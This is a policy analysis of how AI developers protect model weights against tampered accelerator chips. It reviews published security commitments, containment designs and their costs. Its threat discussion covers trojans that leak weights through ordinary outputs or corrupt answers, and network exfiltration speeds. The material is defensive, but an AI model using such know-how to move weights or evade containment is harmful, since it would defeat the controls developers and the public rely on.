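Anthropic described its weight protections in detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules under which more capable models get stricter protection. ASL-3 calls for strong protection against "most attackers" who try to steal the weights.

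Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) excludes the attackers most likely to alter a chip. The company plans for organized criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes "nation-state attackers", sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. State hackers are in scope only when they run broad campaigns using known techniques.

The ASL-3 standard excludes "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" because Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase such a program's ability to do harm. This reasoning makes sense for a state that might use a stolen model to develop weapons, since a strong weapons program would gain little from it. It doesn't cover a state that wants the model for its commercial value or wants to sabotage the next model.

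Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in the same month. Before May 14, 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The amended footnote excludes all state-compromised insiders and anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A technician who swaps an accelerator inside a data center could fall into that group.

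Anthropic lists supply-chain attacks among six routes to the weights, but its examples are software libraries, development tools and cloud providers. The hardware measures it mentions are a restricted list of vetted vendors and centrally managed laptops. Its published plan from October 2024 covered hardware purchases only for employees' computers and accessories. The ASL-3 standard calls for companies to use only trusted hardware, which is a form of assurance.

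Anthropic has relied heavily on rented machines, so its cloud companies have chosen many of the chips that hold its weights. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights can be no more secure than its compute providers, and concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its policy because corporate spies at those providers could get at the weights. A commenter who appears to work at Anthropic replied that this threat is "out of scope for our RSP" and pointed to the May 2025 change.

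The post's general claim is a little too strong, because confidential computing is supposed to let a developer rent machines without trusting the operator. But the claim holds for tampered chips, because the cloud company buys the accelerators and decides how to inspect them, and its customer can't easily correct a bad choice from inside a rented machine.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, since a developer that paused to meet them could let less careful rivals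 take the lead.

Anthropic has committed to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to researching ambitious defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers. It would hold itself to the industry-wide recommendations if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

Full adoption of SL4 would help defend against hostile accelerators because it includes RAND's output cap. Anthropic doesn't recommend SL5, which has a stricter rule on hardware suppliers, for any of its capability thresholds.

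### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In May 2024, OpenAI published six proposals for securing the infrastructure of advanced AI. The one most relevant to chips would extend trusted computing from the host processor to the accelerator. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so developers could encrypt weights that only chosen GPUs could decrypt. The other proposals covered isolated networks, stricter physical security in data centers, AI-specific audits, AI tools for defenders, and overlapping defenses in case one fails. OpenAI also suggested research on verifying supply chains and on remote switches that could isolate a data center or wipe its data.

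A hostile GPU would defeat the identity scheme but not the isolated network. The remote switch could help an attacker who wants to stop the work, unless the developer protects it extremely well. OpenAI proposed these measures as directions for the industry and didn't claim to have built them. Nvidia's later accelerators include a version of the identity scheme.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field. Models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. Nevo objected in 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

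OpenAI has since tightened its controls for at least one model. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls, out of concern that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. These controls could also slow someone trying to steal the weights, but they address a different threat from chips altered before delivery.

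Google DeepMind ties its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's levels. Nevo pointed out in 2025 that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Its 2025 framework recommended SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. The company also warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

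By using RAND's scale, Google DeepMind also takes on its gaps, such as the loose rule on hardware suppliers at SL4.

Nevo offers an explanation for the cautious commitments. A company suffers only part of the damage from a breach. In one of his examples, which closely fits chips, a foreign state plants backdoors to use in a war, and the company's profits don't change in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't may also fall behind them. Both problems are worse for chip trojans than for ordinary hacking, because a dormant trojan causes no losses that would persuade a board to pay for a defense.

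### Anthropic's limits and prototypes

The closest Anthropic has come to containment is limiting how much data can leave the environments that hold its weights, which it had started doing by May 2025. It called these limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. Because of them, its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even a thief with deep access to its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out unnoticed. It also described the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case those become necessary.

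The idea passes the test for leaks, but the actual system is harder to judge because Anthropic gave no figure for the limit and didn't specify whether dedicated hardware enforces it. The system also relies partly on detecting and blocking unusual bandwidth use, which wouldn't catch a trojan that hid data in ordinary answers. On rented machines, the network equipment belongs to the cloud company, so its switches may be part of the trusted computing base.

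In February 2026, Anthropic proposed going further with a small "mock secure research environment". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it would simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, to find out how much these measures slow people down. Anthropic chose this environment and a method for checking a model's outputs as its two projects, and left out another candidate, a study of whether confidential computing could cover the whole process of developing a model.

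In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of the environment from mid-May to the end of September to speed up other security work. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

The outcome was somewhat better than those doubts suggested. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure lost productivity. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped work and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It hadn't focused on matching physical security because it prioritized other work. It plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

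Such a system would defend against a hostile accelerator in much the same way as RAND's design for inference centers, if Anthropic added the physical security that the prototype lacked. Anthropic names theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models as the dangers but doesn't mention tampered chips.

Anthropic's other project addresses altered outputs with a prototype that runs alongside its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic is mainly worried about an attacker who modifies a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

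A signature shows that nobody changed the tokens after the signing step, so it wouldn't reveal that a hostile accelerator had chosen the wrong token. Recomputing the answer could expose the error, but only on chips without the same trojan, and Anthropic hasn't published which hardware it uses for this check.

In October 2026, Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centers and for platform security. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centers and runs more "bare-metal" machines, which have no layer of the cloud company's software between the customer and the hardware. Owning the building would let Anthropic inspect deliveries, choose its switches and install its own rate limiter, but Anthropic would lose whatever checks its cloud companies had been making. It aims to make most of the security improvements on its list by July 2027.

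### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its servers use Apple's own processors. During manufacturing, Apple records each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple checks the server again when it arrives at the data center. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and a user's device won't send data to a server without one.

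The inspection is unusually thorough and would probably reveal an added or replaced component, but it wouldn't reveal a trojan inside one of Apple's processors, because the chip would look the same from the outside.

Apple also limits the damage from a compromised server. It aims to prevent attackers from targeting a particular user, even if they tamper with servers in the supply chain. An outside company relays requests so that Apple's servers don't receive the user's network address, and the system assigns requests to servers without access to the sender's identity.

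If 10 of 10,000 servers were hostile and each request went to one server at random, someone who sent 600 requests in a month would have about a 45 percent chance of reaching a hostile server at least once. The real odds would be somewhat higher, because a device encrypts its request for a small group of servers, any of which could read it. The attacker would get a random collection of requests and usually couldn't tell who had sent them.

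For user data, then, Apple has a good claim to have built for compromised hardware, since it names supply-chain tampering as a threat and limits what an attacker gains from it. Scattering requests across servers doesn't protect weights, though, because every server that runs a model needs the weights, or a share of them, whichever user's request arrives. An attacker with one hostile server would have weights to steal as soon as it started work.

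### Classified clouds

Cloud companies have run air-gapped systems for the US government since at least 2014, when Amazon opened a region for Top Secret work. Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on an isolated cloud in 2024. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on air-gapped machines that customers can run in their own buildings.

Facilities for Top Secret work are the strongest existing examples of protection against leaks, because they combine an air gap with defenses against radio signals and compromised employees.

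The air gap protects a developer's weights much less than it protects an agency's secrets. An agency can keep all its secrets inside, but a developer that also runs the same model on an ordinary commercial cloud has another copy of the weights there, and a thief would go for whichever copy is easier to steal. Isolating the classified copy protects the weights only if every other copy is at least as hard to steal.

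Wrong answers are still a danger. An intelligence analyst who gets a subtly false summary from a corrupted accelerator might have no way to notice. The agencies may have defenses against this, or may formally assume that their chips are hostile, but their threat models aren't public.

### Separate network equipment

Two pieces of equipment that cloud companies use in ordinary data centers come close to containment, although the companies introduced them for other reasons. Amazon's Nitro System moves much of a server's networking onto separate cards that Amazon designed. Customers' software, and any accelerator in the server, has to send outside traffic through these cards, as in IOValve. But the cards are built for speed, and at 100 gigabits per second, which large cloud servers commonly exceed, a one-terabyte model could be sent out in 80 seconds.

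Google connects the racks of its TPU clusters through optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer beams of light from one fiber to another. An ordinary network switch converts the light into electrical signals and reads part of each packet, so a trojan in it could copy or change unencrypted data. The mirrors only redirect the light, though a tampered optical switch could still cut connections or contain an added component that taps the light. A laboratory would find such a component more easily than a few extra gates in a switch chip.

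Google adopted the design mainly for flexibility and cost. It shows that a large AI cluster can work with simpler and less trusted switches, though the accelerators at each end of the fiber still have to behave correctly.

### In-house accelerators

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing its own with the chip company Broadcom. RAND's SL5 benchmark accepts hardware that a developer makes internally, but designing a chip in-house only removes the company that would otherwise sell the finished chip. An outside factory still makes it, outside suppliers still provide the memory, and other firms often help with the design.

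A more important advantage of an in-house design against trojans is that the company has the design files, so a laboratory can compare them with photographs of the finished chip. A buyer of Nvidia's chips usually can't do this.

The files then become a target, because an attacker who knows where a chip stores its keys and weights can design a much smaller and better-aimed trojan. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents related to chip design.

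### Several kinds of chip

Some developers use several kinds of accelerator at once. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. This gives it more capacity and bargaining power, and it could keep part of its service running if one kind of chip stopped working. But each request normally goes to a single type of chip, and nobody checks the answer against what the others would have produced.

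In August 2025, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The fault lasted about a week for one model, even though Anthropic was also serving Claude on other chips then. Any English reader could see these errors, and a trojan that made subtler changes could last much longer.

A real check would send the same request to two kinds of chip, and the developer would have to distinguish harmless rounding differences from deliberate changes.

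Using several kinds of chip increases the risk of theft, because each kind holds a full copy of the weights and a thief needs only one compromised supplier.

| System | Does the owner publicly plan for tampered chips? | If an accelerator is hostile: theft of weights | If an accelerator is hostile: corruption or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on outgoing data | No, and targeted state attacks were out of scope in 2025 | Holds if separate equipment enforces the limit | No protection |
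| Anthropic's isolated prototype | No, though it has the best-resourced attackers in mind | Blocks network leaks, but physical security lags behind | No protection |
| Anthropic's output checks | No, the concern is modified models | No protection | Could catch wrong answers if clean hardware does the checking |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Yes, for users' data | No protection from spreading out requests | No protection |
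| Classified clouds | Not public | Blocks network leaks of that copy | None that is public |
| Amazon's network cards | No | Controls the route, but far too fast to protect weights | No protection |
| Google's optical switches | No | No protection | No protection |
| In-house accelerators | Varies | Has already failed | Has already failed |

### How secure outsiders think the developers are

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, but stressed that no company had stated this publicly. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4 and that some others were at a much lower level. She also thought the industry wasn't on track even to have the option of SL5. Her estimate deserves some weight because she works with the companies' security teams, but it is one person's impression, and the companies don't publish their test results.

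Nevo, writing in the same year, was more definite about SL5. He stated that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company could keep its weights fairly safe on an air-gapped machine, but then it couldn't easily train new models on thousands of accelerators or serve millions of people.

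Both judgments are more than a year old, and the evidence since then is indirect. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues described some of their draft requirements as significant departures from current practice, which suggests that the gap to SL5 was still wide. Their acknowledgments include four Anthropic employees, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. People who would have to carry out such a design have therefore thought about it, but this doesn't show that they have approved a budget for it.

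In August 2026, RAND concluded that proven technology was sufficient for an SL5 inference center. That is more optimistic than Nevo's statement, but RAND was describing a facility that somebody could build. Two months later, Anthropic was still testing small prototypes and planning isolated inference. If Anthropic was typical, the leading developers had gone beyond discussing air gaps by late 2026 but hadn't yet put their main training clusters behind them.

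### What secrecy could hide

The lack of a public example is weaker evidence than it may seem that nobody builds this way, because companies and governments have good reasons to keep their defenses secret. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and a control against hostile chips could be among the redacted goals. It shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Classified systems are even harder to assess because their designs and threat models would not normally become public.

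Developers may also have a commercial reason not to say that they build this way. Only a few companies sell frontier accelerators, and a developer waiting for its next delivery might not want to announce that it treats the supplier's chips as untrusted. A separate rate limiter would work the same way whether it was meant to stop hackers or compromised chips, so the developer could install one and describe it as protection against hackers, as Anthropic does with its limits.

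The more likely a company would be to announce such a cluster, the more its silence should lower our estimate of the chance that it has built one. Suppose we start with an estimate of 20 percent for a particular developer. Hearing nothing lowers it to about 11 percent if half of the companies that built one would announce it, but only to about 18 percent if one in ten would.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against a whole frontier training cluster built this way than against a small facility. Containing thousands of accelerators would take special buildings, unusual network equipment and changes to how hundreds of researchers work, and some of that would probably become known. A developer or an agency could much more easily hide a few racks for running one sensitive model.

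Outsiders may eventually learn more from outside reviews, even if the details stay secret. Anthropic has committed to an outside review of its risk reports when they cover highly capable models and omit important information. The reviewers see nearly everything, publish their judgment of the company's reasoning and comment on whether the redactions were justified. If a developer's report described a defense against hostile accelerators, a reviewer could confirm that the developer plans for them without revealing how.

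## What would it cost, and when would it be worth paying?

Cost may be one reason no company has announced a cluster built for untrusted chips, but nobody seems to have published an estimate. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" in funding. He doesn't say how large they would be or separate the cost of security from the cost of the computers, and an ordinary frontier cluster already costs that much.

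Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction with satellite images and permits, gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), or closer to $30 billion per gigawatt when power for cooling and other overheads is also counted. In October 2026, analysts at the research firm Bernstein put the cost per gigawatt at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave $50 billion the same month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, but a high figure helped him promote a product that speeds up installation. The estimates below assume a cluster of about one gigawatt that costs $40 billion and runs for five years.

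### Buildings and shielding

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues borrow ICD 705, the construction rules for these rooms. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, windows are generally banned, and every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors.

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger rooms at around $500 per square foot, while small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. If the cluster needs a million square feet, accredited space would cost $500 million to $1 billion, or 1.25 to 2.5 percent of the $40 billion.

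That range could be too high, because the developer would have to pay for a building anyway, or too low, because most of these rooms are far smaller than a data center and have far fewer cooling pipes and power lines running through their walls. Labor requirements also raise the price. Plante Moran notes that everyone who works on the construction must be a US citizen and some need security clearances.

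Adding radio shielding after construction can cost much more. Updated rules require the shielding to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects that many existing SCIFs (secure facilities for classified intelligence), if not most, will need a complete rebuild.

No source has estimated what shielded racks would cost for a whole cluster. Bernstein calculates that a one-gigawatt site would hold about 3,557 of Nvidia's Rubin racks. At an assumed $100,000 per enclosure, shielding them would cost about $360 million.

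### Lost performance

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, including power, staff, taxes and the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The estimate rises to $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

At $8.5 billion a year, each percent of lost performance costs $85 million a year. IOValve's network card slowed fine-tuning by 2.1 to 4.1 percent. The same slowdown on this cluster would cost about $180 million to $350 million a year, though nobody has measured the card's effect on a frontier training run. A 10 percent slowdown, the ceiling Gekker and colleagues suggest for a secure weight module, would cost $850 million a year.

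Catching wrong answers by recomputing 1 percent of all calculations on another supplier's chips would cost a similar amount, about $85 million a year.

### Parts, suppliers and staff

The separate devices that limit or direct outgoing data are probably the cheapest part, though no source gives a price for them. An enclave needs only a few, so most of the money would go to designing and checking them. The proof for the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. Five times as much work would cost only $50 million at $500,000 per person-year, and several developers could share the result.

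Adding a second accelerator supplier may not raise hardware costs much. Bernstein puts a gigawatt of AMD's newest racks at $35.7 billion, compared with $39.5 billion for Nvidia's Rubin and $39 billion for Google's TPU v7. Sites with equal power can differ in computing performance, so these figures don't show that AMD is cheaper for the same work. The larger expense would probably be keeping training software running on two kinds of chip, but the sources give no estimate of it. If that took 200 engineers at $500,000 a year each, the annual cost would be $100 million.

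Thiergart and colleagues require at least two people with the highest level of vetting to be present in protected areas at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's technicians, needs an escort with that vetting. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the cost. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so adding a second person at each of 40 posts would take about 200 more employees. At $250,000 each, that is $50 million a year. Finding 200 people who can pass the vetting may be harder than paying them, and escorted repairs would leave broken accelerators idle for longer.

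### Delay and slower research

Delay could easily cost more than any of these. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that delaying a 100-megawatt US data center would cost about $178 million for three months and $550 million for a year. The one-year loss is 5.5 percent of the center's modeled value over 12 years, and exceeds the cost of doubling its electricity price. If losses grow in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $1.8 billion in three months and $5.5 billion in a year.

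Huang put the cost of a three-month delay at a gigawatt site at $10 billion, but he was counting postponed revenue, much of which the site could still earn later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that their own estimates depend on many contestable assumptions. They also point out that a developer that gets more computing power sooner can build better models and win more customers, an advantage that is hard to price.

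Security measures delay a project only if they hold up its slowest part. A typical large US data center takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. If the power connection takes all of that time and the shielded building takes 20 months, the shielding adds no delay. Waiting for a new generation of accelerators with better security features could add a year or more.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much an isolated network slows research, although Anthropic built its prototype environments partly to find out. If researchers worked 10 percent more slowly, a developer would fall about five weeks behind an unrestricted rival every year.

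| Cost | Assumption for a one-gigawatt site | Over five years | Published estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited buildings | 1 million square feet at $500 to $1,000 | $0.5–1 billion | Price only, not floor area |
| Shielded racks | 3,557 racks at $100,000 | $0.4 billion | Number of racks only |
| Lost performance | 2.1 to 4.1 percent slower | $0.9–1.7 billion | Slowdown for fine-tuning only |
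| Repeated calculations | 1 percent of the work | $0.4 billion | No |
| Separate limiters and diodes | 100 person-years | $0.05 billion | No |
| Software for a second supplier | 200 engineers | $0.5 billion | No |
| Vetted staff | A second person at 40 posts | $0.25 billion | No |
| Slower research | None | Unknown | No |
| Three-month delay | Ten times the loss at 100 megawatts | $1.8 billion | Yes, for 100 megawatts |

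Excluding the costs of delay and slower research, the total is about $3 billion to $4.3 billion, or 7 to 11 percent of the cluster's price. A developer would want most of these measures anyway, to stop hackers, insiders and eavesdroppers. The only measures aimed mainly at hostile chips are the repeated calculations and the second supplier's software, which together cost about $0.9 billion.

### The break-even rule

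A defense is worth its price if

C < p × r × L

where C is the added cost, p is the chance of an attack through the chips during the cluster's life, r is the share of the loss that the defense prevents, and L is the loss if the attack succeeds.

In an invented example, defenses against hostile chips cost $1.2 billion, or 3 percent of the cost of a $40 billion cluster, and would prevent 80 percent of a $500 billion loss from an attack. They would save $400 billion if an attack came, so they would pay for themselves if the probability of an attack were above 0.3 percent.

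The $500 billion includes harm to everyone, such as damage done with a stolen model or the loss of a country's technical lead. If the company would bear only $50 billion of that, its break-even point is ten times higher, at 3 percent. If the true chance is between 0.3 and 3 percent, the defenses are worth buying for society but not for the company.

This gap is the externality that Nevo blames for weak security. At a 1 percent chance, the defenses would save society $4 billion on average but the company only $0.4 billion. The company would lose $0.8 billion by buying them, so a government would have to cover at least that much or require the defenses. Requiring them of every developer would also keep careful companies from falling behind their rivals.

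The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Case | C | r | Break-even p, loss of $500 billion | Break-even p, loss of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.2 billion | 0.8 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Defenses also delay the cluster by three months | $3 billion | 0.8 | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| Defenses stop 90 percent of theft but no sabotage, and theft is 60 percent of the loss | $1.2 billion | 0.54 | 0.44% | 4.4% |
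| Defenses mostly fail against a leading state | $1.2 billion | 0.2 | 1.2% | 12% |

The rule also shows that assurance and containment are each worth less once the other is in place. Suppose that inspection halves the chance of a hostile chip getting in, and that containment prevents 80 percent of the harm if one does. Together they prevent 90 percent of the expected harm, so inspection adds only 10 percentage points once containment is in place. At a 0.3 percent chance of attack and a $500 billion loss, those 10 points are worth $150 million. If the developer starts with inspection instead, containment adds 40 points, worth $600 million.

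The hardest number to find is p. RAND's backdoor score can't serve as p, because it isn't specific to accelerators or to well-defended developers.

### How much of an expected loss to spend

The break-even rule shows whether a package of defenses is better than nothing, but a smaller package might be better still. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models this problem by assuming that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. For the two families of curves it uses to relate spending to breach risk, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it expects without the extra protection.

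Suppose the expected loss is $4 billion and spending z billion dollars on security divides it by 1 + z. Spending $1 billion cuts the expected loss to $2 billion, for a total cost of $3 billion. Spending a second billion cuts the expected loss only to $1.33 billion and raises the total cost to $3.33 billion. The best choice is to spend $1 billion, a quarter of the original expected loss, though spending $2 billion is still better than spending nothing.

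In the example with a $500 billion loss, the $1.2 billion package stays under the 37 percent limit only if the expected loss is at least $3.3 billion. That requires a chance of attack of about 0.65 percent, roughly twice the break-even figure.

The 37 percent limit depends on assumptions that fit chip attacks poorly. Gordon and Loeb assume that the number of attempted attacks doesn't depend on the defense, but a state that meets a strong defense may switch to another target or method. They also assume that small changes in spending bring small changes in protection, but a partial air gap is useless. Their model covers a company that cares only about average losses, and it excludes catastrophes and the protection of national assets. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other curves relating spending to protection can justify spending half of the expected loss or more. The limit is therefore more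 useful to a company estimating its own losses than to a government worried about a stolen weapon-grade model.

### Which defenses to buy first

An attacker who can choose will take the easiest route that works, so strengthening a harder one achieves little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 60 percent chance of success through software, 50 percent through an insider, 30 percent through a break-in and 5 percent through altered chips, and that these chances are independent. A state that tries all four succeeds about 86.7 percent of the time. If the developer makes the chips perfectly safe and changes nothing else, the figure falls only to 86 percent.

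If the developer first cuts the chance of success through each of the other three routes to 2 percent, the state succeeds 10.6 percent of the time. Making the chips safe then lowers that to 5.9 percent, a reduction of 4.7 percentage points instead of 0.7. In the break-even rule, p should therefore count only chip attacks that the attacker couldn't replace with an easier method.

In 2025, attackers could still steal weights by routes other than the chips. A report that year, covered by TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither existing data centers nor AI companies could stop a state from stealing weights. A developer in that position would gain more from fixing its software and watching for insiders than from dissecting accelerators.

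Some containment measures should be funded early because they restrain hackers as well as compromised chips. These include hardware limits on outgoing data and isolated networks, and the risk of trojans doesn't have to justify their whole cost. Measures that mainly address chips, such as a second accelerator supplier or laboratory inspection of circuits, can be funded later. But planning for some of them has to start early, because a vendor can't add a security feature to a chip that is already in production.

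### One design in many clusters

The cheapest-route argument applies to one target at a time, but an attacker who alters a chip's master design could reach every cluster that uses it. Epoch AI reports that Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia accelerators in their large data centers, while Google mainly uses its own chips and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. A state might therefore spend heavily on one such attack, since the cost could be spread over many victims.

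For theft, there are probably too few targets to make altering a chip design cheaper than using insiders, even though one altered design could reach many companies. If altering a design costs $1 billion and an insider operation costs $20 million per target, the chip attack is cheaper only with more than 50 targets, and far fewer companies train frontier models. The altered chips would also need a way to send the weights out of each site, which adds work for every target. A state that already has people inside the chip company has paid most of the $1 billion, so it may still find the chip attack cheapest.

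Sabotage is different, because bribing employees at a dozen companies is a poor way to stop all their clusters on the same day. At the yearly cost Epoch AI gives, a one-gigawatt cluster left idle for three months wastes about $2.1 billion. If a trojan caused a three-month outage for half of the 15.7 gigawatts of server power at the 99 large sites Epoch AI tracks, the waste would be nearly $17 billion, not counting the harm to everyone who relied on those sites. The report that TIME covered also warned that China might delay shipments of repair parts, which could prolong an outage.

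The possibility of a shared trojan justifies spending some money earlier, mostly on work whose cost companies can share. If a thorough laboratory examination of one design cost $100 million, 20 buyers could split it at $5 million each. A single buyer that paid the full cost would be protecting its competitors for free, so a government or the chip vendor is more likely to organize the examination.

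### Would any company accept these demands?

Critics of SL5 argue that no company would accept its isolation and supply-chain requirements, whatever the calculations show. They expect companies to adopt weaker substitutes and treat them as equivalent. Some also doubt that the full set of measures could protect weights in daily use for two years against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

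Isolation is harder to accept than the expense because it slows researchers while rivals keep working normally. Money alone probably isn't the obstacle. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the price of a data center campus for Oracle in Michigan rose from an estimated $7 billion to $16 billion in about a year. The developer didn't explain the difference, and the project may have changed. Even so, a 3 percent security premium on $16 billion would be $480 million, about a twentieth of the increase.

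Companies accept strict rules when a customer insists on them. US defense contractors had to plan by the end of 2025 how they would meet the updated SCIF rules, according to Area Development, and agencies generally give them four to five years to comply. If AI developers started on a similar schedule now, they would miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

One reply to the critics is that companies can prepare now and turn on the strictest measures later. Nevo recommends this approach, which he calls creating optionality, and the Task Force's six-month goal for switching to SL5 depends on it. IAPS adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start. Suppose preparation costs $400 million and saves a one-gigawatt site a year's delay if SL5 becomes necessary. If that delay would cost the estimated $5.5 billion, preparation pays off when the chance of needing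 SL5 is above about 7 percent.

Delaying these defenses works better for containment than for assurance. A developer can add an outbound limit later, but nobody can go back and vet the factory that made the accelerators already in its racks. Delay also leaves the weights exposed until the defenses are in place, and the developer would then have to accept slower research just when its models had become most valuable.

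The other reply is to protect a small inference site first, such as the centers that RAND proposes. RAND's summary gives no price, but Bernstein's figures allow a rough estimate. A five-megawatt site would hold about 18 Rubin racks at $7.5 million each, so the computers would cost about $135 million. Each rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model many times over. Ten thousand square feet of accredited space would add only $10 million, even at $1,000 per square foot.

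A site of this size wouldn't protect copies of the same weights on an ordinary training cluster, but it would let developers measure several items in the cost table, including how long escorted repairs take and how much speed they lose to the security equipment.
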